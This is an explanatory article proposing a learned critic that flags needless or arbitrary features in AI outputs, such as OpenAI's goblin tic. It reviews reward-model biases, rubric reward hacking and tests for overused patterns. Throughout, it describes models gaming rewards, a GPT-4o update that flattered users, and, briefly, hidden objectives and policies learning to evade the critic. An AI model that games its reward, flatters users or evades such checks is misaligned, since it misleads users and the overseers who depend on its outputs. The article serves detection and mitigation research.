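# Using a second learned critic to flag unnecessary or arbitrary features in AI outputs

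## How training rewards features nobody asked for

Developers finish training a language model by having it write answers and rewarding some over others. This can give the model habits that nobody asked for, such as overusing a metaphor, adding needless caveats, or putting the same spice in one recipe after another. A developer who knows about a habit can write a rule against it. Developers can also train a separate model, a critic, to flag anything in the outputs that the task does not call for, including habits that no one has noticed yet. In April 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made public an episode that illustrates why such a critic is desirable.

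### The goblin episode

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) dates the first clear sign to November 2025, just after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users were complaining that the model had become oddly familiar in conversation, and staff began to count its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" in the model's answers asked colleagues to count those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The figures did not look alarming at the time because no test score had dropped, no training metric had jumped, and a single "goblin" in an answer was harmless.

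Mentions of the creatures returned with GPT-5.4, more often than before, and this time the staff compared the personalities that ChatGPT offered its users. The Nerdy personality used a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. It told the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to puncture pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which made the word about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. If the model had picked up the word from an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

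The Nerdy prompt accounted for some of the whimsy, but not for the increase in goblin mentions from one release to the next, so OpenAI examined the training itself. In this phase of training, the model writes many answers to the same task, and automatic scorers, which OpenAI calls reward signals, rate each one. With help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the staff compared the scores of answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with those of answers to the same task that did not. Comparing answers within each task helps keep the effect of the task from being mistaken for the effect of the word, since some tasks earn high scores whatever the model writes and some invite talk of monsters. The scorer that OpenAI had built to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, rating the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets that the staff audited.

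That is good evidence of where the pressure came from, but it does not show that the word itself raised the score. An answer with a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the scorer may have rewarded the playfulness. OpenAI also reports the share of datasets in which creature answers scored higher, but not by how much. Removing the goblin from an answer, changing nothing else and scoring it again would show whether the word itself made a difference.

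The scorer applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same relative proportion, though the rate without the prompt started much lower. This happened partly because one model serves both settings, and partly because of a feedback loop. The scorer rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain the tic. The model then produces the tic more often, and developers reuse some of its output for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns by imitating example answers. This training makes the model even more likely to produce the tic. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

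Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, deliberately produced the same kind of spread. They fine-tuned two small open models on answers that always contained the word "goblin", under the single system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". One of them, Qwen3-4B, then mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under that prompt and in 39.4% of its answers under other prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. Across 120 models trained on four different behaviours, a habit tended to stay more confined to its training prompt the further that prompt moved the model's internal state from its default (the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama). The goblin models learned by imitation, not from a reward, so the result bears mainly on the fine-tuning half of OpenAI's loop. It suggests that a tic that starts under an eccentric prompt can spread much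 further once developers train on it under an ordinary one.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the scorer that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. It never launched with Nerdy but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees who tried it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reports that the instruction appears there twice. The instruction forbids any mention of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the public noticed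 that line before OpenAI gave its explanation.

An instruction of this kind hides the habit in one product but doesn't change the model. A list of banned words also doesn't cover drawings. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that Jakub Pachocki, who leads research at OpenAI, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

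### Policy, reward and reward model

The training behind this episode is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a numerical reward based on how well it did. The system being trained is called the policy, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the rule an agent uses to decide what to do in a given state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next fragment of text, so the policy is the model whose outputs are being judged.

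OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how training with rewards works. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Developers combine several signals, which may cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the resulting model.

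A program can check some of these things, such as whether code passes its tests. For most of what people want from an answer there is no such program, and developers train a reward model instead. They show people two responses to the same query and record which one each person prefers. The reward model learns to give every response a score so that the differences between scores predict the choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The policy then trains to raise r, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. (OpenAI does not say whether the Nerdy scorer was a reward model of this sort.)

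A small preference in the reward can create a habit. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy case in which a model answers simple questions about objects. A correct answer earns 1.0, and on questions about colour each needless intensifier, such as "actually" or "indeed", adds 0.1. "A banana is yellow" scores 1.0, "A banana is actually yellow" scores 1.1, and "A banana is actually green" scores only 0.1. Although correctness counts for far more than style, ordinary training led the model to use "actually" and "indeed" frequently.

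The reason is how the training method scales rewards. Ward and colleagues used GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer with the others written for the same prompt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers without intensifiers, two right and two wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the right answers get a push of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Now suppose all four answers are right, but two contain "actually", which earns a bonus of 0.1. The rewards are 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, with an average of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so the answers with "actually" get +1 and the plain ones −1. When the answers no longer differ in correctness, dividing by the smaller standard deviation makes a bonus worth a tenth of a correct answer affect training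 as strongly as correctness did.

### Reward hacking and the features that reward models like

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described a game-playing agent that put collecting reward ahead of every other measure of success. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem more formally. It separates the true objective, which nobody can measure directly, from the proxy reward that training uses instead. In these terms, hacking occurs when training shifts the policy towards outputs that do well on the proxy but worse on the true objective. According to the survey, the most common form is exploiting surface features such as length, politeness and formatting. The cause is typically the reward model,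 which *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes as relying on features that correlate with reward and missing genuine quality.

The goblins fit this definition awkwardly. Under the Nerdy prompt, a goblin metaphor was arguably the playful language OpenAI wanted, and a user might have enjoyed it. The Nerdy scorer was switched off for ordinary answers, so goblins there received no Nerdy reward, but they were still unwanted. A detector built to find only reward hacking in the strict sense could have missed the habit, which is one reason to define the target in terms of what a task needs.

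In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues measured how much reward models favour five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They used the kind of rewriting test that the goblin audit lacked. For each feature, they took answers to 100 queries and had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate that feature while keeping the rest the same. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for instance, healthy blood pressure becomes "hemodynamic homeostasis". The model then rewrote the exaggerated answer into a plain version, so that both answers in the pair carried the marks of rewriting. Reward models, chatbots acting as judges and people chose between the two, with three people judging each pair.

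The automatic judges preferred the exaggerated version more than 60% of the time and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For reward models, disagreement passed 50% on jargon and vagueness. It was only about 15% on lists, because people liked them too, so a critic that treated every bulleted list as padding would raise many false alarms. The reward models' training data partly explains the disagreement. When only one response contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time, and a reward model can turn that slight preference into a rule of thumb. In the rewritten pairs, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choice and at −0.12 with the human one.

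Better reward models have not removed the problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five high-quality reward models, including the best then available, and still found biases towards length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found that scores favoured the style of particular models and varied with the order of the answers, two biases that earlier work had not reported. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates explanations for a reward model's scores. From 50 pairs of responses, it extracted six candidate biases in one reward model, including redundant elaboration and polished or prestigious language.

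A company can also release a model with this kind of fault even when its own testers sense a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. The update had done well in tests, and trial users liked it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured flattery. OpenAI later partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably helped weaken the main signal limiting flattery.

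### A second judge

In both episodes, someone sensed a problem before any tool was measuring it. A second critic, a learned model separate from the reward model, would measure such problems by looking for features an output does not need. It would flag each suspect feature with a probability, a written criticism or both.

The word "critic" already has another meaning in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, the actor is the policy and the critic is a value estimator, which predicts how much reward the policy will collect from a given point onwards. Training reinforces actions that turn out better than predicted. The value estimator takes the reward as given, so if the reward is higher for outputs with goblins, an accurate estimator predicts more reward wherever a goblin is likely. To flag the goblins as unnecessary, the second critic needs a standard separate from the reward.

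The reward model scores an output's overall quality with a single number, which can be high for an answer that is excellent apart from a goblin and does not identify the goblin as the flaw. The second critic flags features that the task does not explain, so its judgment depends on the prompt. A goblin in a reply about folklore fits the task. Under the Nerdy prompt, the task calls for a playful metaphor, but many creatures would serve as well as a goblin, so the choice is arbitrary. In a bug report, the whole metaphor is unnecessary because the report works as well without it. Because one arbitrary choice is harmless, the critic, or a search built around it, has to examine many outputs together to distinguish a preference for goblins from chance.

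Listing habits by hand is slower and depends on someone having noticed them. The goblin audit began with two words that one researcher happened to have seen, and the raccoons and pigeons were found much later. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a marketing firm's count of writing habits, suggests the same pattern on a larger scale. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, uses em dashes, the most notorious mark of machine prose, 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, but it says what things are not at 12 times the rate of human writers. The count cannot show why only one habit faded, but people had joked publicly about em dashes for years.

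No published system does the whole job of a second critic, but the nearest ones each do part of it. *Hodoscope* (2026) groups the actions of AI agents and highlights distinctive clusters of behaviour before anyone has written a rule for them. People then decide whether a cluster is a fault. In *RLAC* (2025), a learned critic proposes likely failures in a text or program, an external checker confirms or rejects them, and the critic and the policy train against each other. This removes the need to list every criterion in advance, but it requires a checker. Checkers exist for false statements and broken functions, but not for unnecessary details such as a superfluous goblin.

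Put in order, the whole task looks like this:

1. Decide which features of an output are unnecessary or arbitrary, given what the user asked for.
2. Train the critic on outputs whose flaws the trainers already know, including flaws that they planted themselves.
3. Keep training the critic as the policy changes in response to it.
4. Search large numbers of outputs for regularities, meaning features that recur more often than the tasks or a comparison model can explain.
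5. Judge whether a regularity is an idle tic or the trace of a hidden objective, a goal that shapes the model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose.
6. Choose what to do about a flag. OpenAI's choices in the goblin case were to drop a reward, filter the data and add an instruction.
7. Test whether the policy has learned to get past the critic while keeping the habit.

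## What hand-written reward rules catch and miss

A written rule is a reward or penalty that people specify by hand. Several of the habits described so far look easy to handle this way, by subtracting some reward whenever an answer contains "goblin", runs long or repeats itself. Training already relies heavily on such rules, so a second critic is worth adding only for the faults they miss.

### Filters, penalties and format checks

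A word filter searches each output for listed strings and lowers the reward, or discards the output, if it finds one. It takes almost no compute to run. It wrongly penalizes some outputs because a word that is a tic in one answer can be the right word in another, as OpenAI found with "frog". Trained models can make the same mistake without any filter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how some 2023 chat models, including Claude 2.1, refused to help users kill a Linux process, apparently because of the word "kill". A filter also misses close substitutes, so a policy that loses reward for "goblin" can write "imp" just as often without penalty.

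Word lists are safer for measuring a model's outputs than for rewarding them. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, three experts each listed words that signal reflection, such as "wait" and "mistake", and merged their lists. The model's use of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on and spiked after step 8,000. The list tracked a habit that nobody had deliberately trained, but only because the experts had guessed which words to look for.

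A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token, a word-sized fragment of text. Developers still use length penalties. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different one for each of the model's reasoning modes, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a variant trained with a reduced penalty so that DeepSeek could study longer reasoning.

Suppose a length penalty subtracts 0.001 from the reward for each token. For a needless 20-token flourish, such as a closing metaphor, it subtracts 0.02. If the reward model adds 0.30 for the flourish, the net gain is 0.28, and the policy keeps it. For a needed 200-token caveat, such as a warning about mixing a drug with alcohol, the penalty subtracts 0.20. If the reward model adds only 0.05 for the caveat, including it lowers the reward by 0.15. Raising the penalty makes this worse, because removing the flourish would take a penalty above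 0.015 per token, which would subtract more than 3.00 for the caveat. A length penalty first removes the features that add the least reward per token, so a feature the reward model overvalues is among the last to go.

GRPO's reward scaling can magnify the damage. If half the answers to a prompt contain the caveat and their rewards are otherwise equal, dividing by the standard deviation turns the 0.15 deduction into an advantage of −1, the same as for the wrong answers in the earlier example.

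A repetition penalty counts words or phrases that recur within one output. It catches a model stuck in a loop, but it also penalises the refrain of a song and the defined terms of a contract. It misses a metaphor that appears once in each of ten thousand answers, because no single answer repeats it.

Format and language checks test the form of an output. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, earned one reward for a correct answer and another, with the same weight, for putting its reasoning between the required tags. It also mixed English and Chinese as it reasoned. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added a third reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. In a trial on a smaller model, the mixing grew steadily worse without this reward and stayed under control with it. Maths results held up and coding results fell slightly, which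 DeepSeek accepted in exchange for reasoning that people could read. But the reward falls even when a model has a good reason to switch languages, such as quoting a German statute in the original while reasoning in English.

### DeepSeek's argument for rules

These misfires are at least easy to diagnose, because anyone can read the rule and see why it fired. Rules also take little enough compute to run on every output. The praise, polish and confident tone that sway a reward model do not change a word count or the result of running a program. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based checks "resistant to manipulation or exploitation" and says that the company used them wherever it could.

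*DeepSeek-R1*, which appeared the following month, took this further. DeepSeek used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had observed that they are prone to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing and complicates the process. With rewards only for accuracy and format, R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. However, higher scores don't always mean that the reward was sound. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites work in which random and even incorrect rewards worked as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math.

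DeepSeek made this argument about tasks with checkable answers. For general requests, it did train R1 against a reward model for helpfulness, and it saw the reward hacking it had warned about. The reward rose while the model's results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, got worse. DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of training. It also acknowledged that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, where most needless metaphors and caveats appear. Its reasoning is therefore a strong argument against replacing a maths checker with a learned judge, but a much weaker one against using a critic for prose, which has no such checker. Both of its objections would still apply to a second critic whose flags fed into the reward.

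DeepSeek has since returned to learned judges in a different form. *DeepSeek-V3.2* used a generative reward model, a language model that evaluates answers in words, to score part of its search agent's training data against written rubrics. By 2026, *DeepSeek-V4* had kept simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify and dropped conventional reward models for the rest. On those harder tasks, the policy itself judges answers using rubrics, and it is trained to evaluate answers as well as write them. DeepSeek reports robust scoring with little human annotation. The weakness for catching tics is that a judge that shares the policy's weights may also share its preferences. Fein and colleagues had already found that reward models favoured the style of particular models.

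### Rubric items

A rubric item is a plain-language rule, such as "states the maximum daily dose", and a language model checks whether an answer meets it. The reward is usually the weight of the items met divided by the total weight of all items. *AutoRule* (2025) describes one older, related approach, in which DeepMind's researchers wrote rules of behaviour for a chatbot called Sparrow, had people mark violations, and trained a model on those marks. This reduced the violations.

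Rubrics extend rules to qualities that no program can check, but a person or model has to write the items for each prompt, and a judge has to read every answer. *DR Tulu* (2025) argues that concrete items leave less room for the judge's biases and keep scores consistent from run to run, but some room for bias remains. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models the judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, where the bias includes favoring length, flattery and answers that assert their own quality. In this model, reward hacking is training that increases the bias term.

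The most detailed evidence comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small open model on medical and science questions. One judge marked the answers against rubrics during training, and a panel of three frontier models marked the same answers afterwards. When the training judge was weak, many of the gains were false. In the medical runs, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited rubric items early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

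Using a stronger judge did not fix the rubric's flaws. In the medical run with that judge, when using the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The contents of the rubrics probably explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 rubric items by what the judge had to check. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check whether claims are true or that something is absent carried only 8.6%. A rubric writer can list what a good answer should include, but not every way an answer can be bloated or beside the point. An unnecessary feature therefore usually loses no points under such a rubric, and it may happen to satisfy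 an item. This evidence is correlational, and the team trained each configuration only once.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the incentive more directly, by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed:

| Edit to the answer | Items summed separately | Items grouped | Grouped, with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
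| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the ordinary sum, neither the needless test nor the missing recommendation made a real difference, since a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved each reward by about one point. Training followed these incentives, raising the rubric score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physician-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which required that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

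Cutting the answers' length by 42% did not change the physicians' score, so length does not seem to explain the loss. Grouping the items, and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every item in it, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method also gives each group a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. This brought the score back to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

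Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to what rubrics leave out, whereas *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up item scores, which lets a policy make up for a missed decision with advice that nobody requested. For unnecessary features, the first explanation seems more accurate, because grouping items reduced the score for the needless test only slightly, and the larger penalty came from clauses that name failures in advance.

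Rubric training does not make answers worse in every area. In the same experiments, judges that were not shown the rubric preferred the trained models in writing and dialogue. But those judges were also language models, and Bharadwaj and colleagues have shown that such judges readily favour surface features.

*RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in rubrics before training begins. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out a random subset of rubric items at every training step so that the policy doesn't keep training on the same list. This makes a fixed rubric harder to exploit, but it doesn't add items that the rubric is missing.

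### Habits that a word search cannot find

These rules only catch faults that someone has already described. The goblins were unusually easy to catch because "goblin" is a rare word that rarely belongs in a bug report. Suppose a model adds cumin to too many recipes. A search for the word also returns every curry and chilli that needs it, and each recipe is defensible on its own. The fault is in how often cumin appears compared with how often the dishes call for it. Other habits have no characteristic word. For example, a coding model might handle errors that cannot occur, or a planning assistant might divide every project into three phases. If a shopping assistant never mentions the cheapest option, there is no text to search for.

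Hand-written rules can catch only some of the five features that Bharadwaj and colleagues studied. A program can measure length and list formatting, and a dictionary would catch some jargon, but a person or model has to read the response to detect flattery and vagueness.

Nobody has measured what share of trained habits a word search would miss, so the claim that it would miss most of them rests on argument. Known cases are a poor guide because people tend to discover the habits that leave a searchable word. Research on rules also gives the claim some support. *AutoRule* notes that suitable rules are hard to identify because human preferences are opaque. *RLAC* adds that the list of things to check can be endless and that it is unclear how to weight them.

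A learned critic reads the prompt and the answer together, so it can judge whether a particular recipe needs cumin. It can also learn from examples to recognise kinds of padding that no one has described. But a critic takes more compute to run than hand-written rules do, its reasons are harder to inspect, and the policy may learn to get high scores from it without improving its answers.

### Choosing a rule, a critic or both

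A developer can start by trying to write the habit down. If nobody can describe it, a rule is impossible, and the developer needs a critic or a search across many outputs. Otherwise, the next step is to write the simplest detector that might work and run it on ordinary outputs. The developer then reads, say, 200 outputs that it matched and 200 that it did not. The first sample gives the detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, and the second gives some idea of what it misses.

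A detector should become a rule if its matches are nearly always correct and it misses few cases. Detectors for mixed languages and broken formatting will often qualify. If a detector finds the habit but many of its matches are legitimate uses, as with "frog", the rule can select candidates with little compute, and the critic can check each one against its prompt. If the detector misses many cases, the habit has more forms than the rule describes, and the critic has to check unmatched outputs as well.

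Rules can also constrain a learned component. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the policy writes its own rubric and earns reward for meeting it, so it has an incentive to write a few trivial items. The paper adds a format reward to discourage this.

A rule can detect a feature accurately and still apply the wrong penalty, so the editing test from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* is worth running before training. The developer adds a needless feature to some answers, deletes a needed one from others, paraphrases a third set to measure noise, and compares the total rewards. In the length example, adding the flourish raises the reward by 0.28 and deleting the caveat raises it by 0.15, though both changes make the answer worse. Before adjusting the length penalty, the developer should therefore correct the reward model's preference for flourishes or have a critic judge the two passages separately.

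## Deciding which features are unnecessary or arbitrary

To train the critic, developers first need definitions of "unnecessary" and "arbitrary" that raters can apply. A feature of an answer, such as a flourish or a caveat, is unnecessary if removing it leaves the task done as well as before. It is arbitrary if other choices would have served equally well. In a removal test, an editor deletes the feature and raters compare the two versions. In a swap test, the editor replaces the feature with an alternative before the comparison. The results can serve as labels for training the critic to predict the raters' judgments from the prompt and the original answer. This use of the tests is a proposal, but researchers have already edited single features of answers to find out which ones reward models score highly, and much of their method applies here.

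### The removal test

Suppose a model that answers personal finance questions keeps comparing things, such as emergency funds and pensions, to a lighthouse. A developer collects 180 of these answers, and an editor deletes the comparison from each one and repairs the surrounding sentence. Raters see the two versions in random order, without knowing which is the original, and say which serves the user better or whether they are equally good. They judge 10 answers to be worse without the comparison, perhaps because the user had asked for an analogy or a later paragraph refers back to it. They judge the other 170 to be as good or better without it, so 94% of the comparisons are unnecessary.

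The raters need the option of a tie. If they must pick a winner between equally good versions, they will favour the original about half the time by chance, and the comparison will look necessary in about half of the answers. Some of the 10 losses may also be mistakes. To estimate how many, the developer can show the raters pairs that differ only in wording. If the raters prefer the original in 5% of those pairs too, most of the 10 losses are probably noise.

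The reward model can't be used to rate which features are necessary, because it may be what taught the model to add them. A reward model that adds 0.30 for a flourish would rate nearly every flourish as necessary. Other language models are only somewhat safer as raters. When Bharadwaj and colleagues tested flattery, language models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

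### Editing one feature at a time

Editing thousands of answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually have a language model do it, but the model tends to change more than they asked. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instructions told it to change. They showed the problem by changing whether film reviews started with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. One review, full of typos, began with "It" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with "Great" and also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that the reward model penalizes opening vowels, even though the typo fixes could explain the higher score.

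They address this by rewriting each text twice, a method Bharadwaj and colleagues later used to test surface features. When GPT-4o rewrote the typo-free version to begin with "It" again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the opening letter made no difference. As the researchers added more typos to the reviews that began with vowels, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

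The correction works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and those effects don't interact with the feature under test. This is doubtful for the lighthouse comparison, because a model that puts a comparison back in may write a better or worse one than the policy did. Plain deletion with a human check is probably safer for a feature confined to one sentence, and double rewriting is more useful for features spread through a whole answer, such as tone or vagueness.

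Formatting allows a cleaner edit than either. For *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made 500 pairs of answers by taking formatted answers and removing only the Markdown symbols, such as those for headings and bold type. A script confirmed that no symbols remained, and the researchers read 50 pairs to check that the content had not changed. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that ordinary text can't be edited to change exactly one attribute, so it uses model rewrites that aim to change little else. It also uses rewrites that deliberately damage attributes that should matter, so that a reward model learns to detect their loss. A critic needs such examples too, or it may learn that anything an editor can delete is unnecessary.

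Reber and colleagues distinguish between the effect of removing a feature from answers that have it and the effect of adding it to answers that lack it. The two can differ substantially, and a removal test measures the first. If people dislike jargon that a researcher added to a plain answer, that doesn't show that the jargon in a specialist's answer is unnecessary.

### The swap test

Now suppose the user asks for an image to explain an emergency fund, and the model uses a lighthouse. Deleting the lighthouse would leave the request unmet, so it would count as necessary under the removal test. But an anchor, a spare tyre or an umbrella might explain the idea as well. The editor substitutes each of these for the lighthouse, and raters compare the results blind. If all four images work equally well, the choice is arbitrary. A single arbitrary choice is not a fault, because a writer has to pick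 something. The choice becomes suspect when the model picks the same image nearly every time even though the alternatives work equally well.

Entropy measures how varied the picks are. If option i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, in bits. It is zero when the model always makes the same choice and highest when all the options are equally likely. For four equally likely images it is 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find out which one the model picked. Suppose the model picks the lighthouse 90% of the time and each of the other images 3.3% of the time. The lighthouse contributes 0.9 × 0.152, or about 0.14 bits, and the other three together contribute 0.1 × 4.907, or about 0.49 bits. The total is 0.63 bits. Raising 2 to that power gives the effective number of options, about 1.5, so the model's choices are about as varied as if it had one and a half equally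 likely images instead of four. (A free choice can also carry a hidden message, which is a different reason to watch it.)

The alternatives have to be good. If the editor can produce only clumsy images, the lighthouse will look necessary by comparison. Better candidates can come from the model's own rarer answers to the same prompt, or from what people write.

Training can make a model favour one answer even when raters have no favourite. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people rated each of 750 answers to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less well among answers of similar quality. According to the paper, reward models give different scores to answers that people like equally, so models trained on those scores learn to overvalue one of them. In the lighthouse example, a small, meaningless difference in score would be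 enough to displace the anchor.

### People have favourites too

People don't choose images evenly either, and some images are popular because readers understand them at once, so we shouldn't expect 2 bits from a good writer. A dispute over metaphors for time shows how much the judgment depends on the baseline.

Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. On a two-dimensional map of the answers' meanings, they saw a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They took this as a sign that language models are converging on the same ideas. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%. The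 many less common comparisons included sculptors, pickpockets and glaciers. Some answers offered several metaphors. Among the 617 that gave only one, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number of options was 1.86, or about 0.9 bits.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the river's dominance is consistent with both a collapse in the models' variety and a faithful copy of human habits. It looks like a severe tic if the standard is an even choice among metaphors, but the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back to Heraclitus, and neither team measured how often people choose it.

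The same problem affects measures of how similar whole answers are. Jiang and colleagues scored similarity on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, and found that a model's answers to one prompt averaged above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers to unrelated prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but those answers share no topic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored about 0.7, and 20–32% of pairs exceeded 0.8. Same-prompt pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real, but less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

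Judging the lighthouse therefore requires a reference distribution. Relative entropy, Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ), measures how far the model's choices pᵢ depart from reference choices qᵢ, and it is zero when they match. Suppose people who answer the same finance questions pick the lighthouse 40% of the time and each of the other images 20%. The relative entropy is then 0.79 bits, a large departure. If people pick the lighthouse 85% of the time and the others 5% each, it is only 0.02 bits. The model's own entropy is 0.63 bits in both cases, so we cannot use entropy alone to distinguish a peculiar habit from a common one.

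Human answers to the same prompts make the best reference, but they are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online workers and discarded it because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. Older human text avoids that problem but rarely answers the same questions. The developer can also compare the policy with another model. Comparing it with its own version from before training with rewards shows what that training added, but misses any habit the earlier version already had. A model from another company may also share the habit. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of different models. Whichever reference the developer uses, they have to compare how often a feature appears across thousands of outputs before calling a difference a habit.

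### Counting overused patterns

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) make the most direct attempt to find such habits in model text. "Slop" commonly means the stock phrasing of machine prose. For each model, they generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing and divided the frequency of every word and short phrase by its frequency in human text. In the output of Gemma-3-12B, a small open model from Google, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human writing, and "heart hammered ribs" (the method drops small words such as "against") was 1,192 times as frequent. Related models shared many patterns, but different families had different ones, so a single list would not suit every model.

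These ratios help find candidates for the two tests. A ratio can be large because the word is very rare in the reference text, since hardly anyone outside fantasy fiction writes "Elara". Single words were compared with a general table of word frequencies, so a word that belongs in fiction, such as "shimmered", would score high even in a human novelist's work. Exact counts can also miss a habit whose wording varies. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that a model's stock phrases are closer to stock sequences of meaning, whose words the model can swap for synonyms or give different endings. It therefore proposes reducing words to their dictionary forms before comparing texts. In samples of about eight million words each, the human text contained 122,758 distinct words and the model text 46,260.

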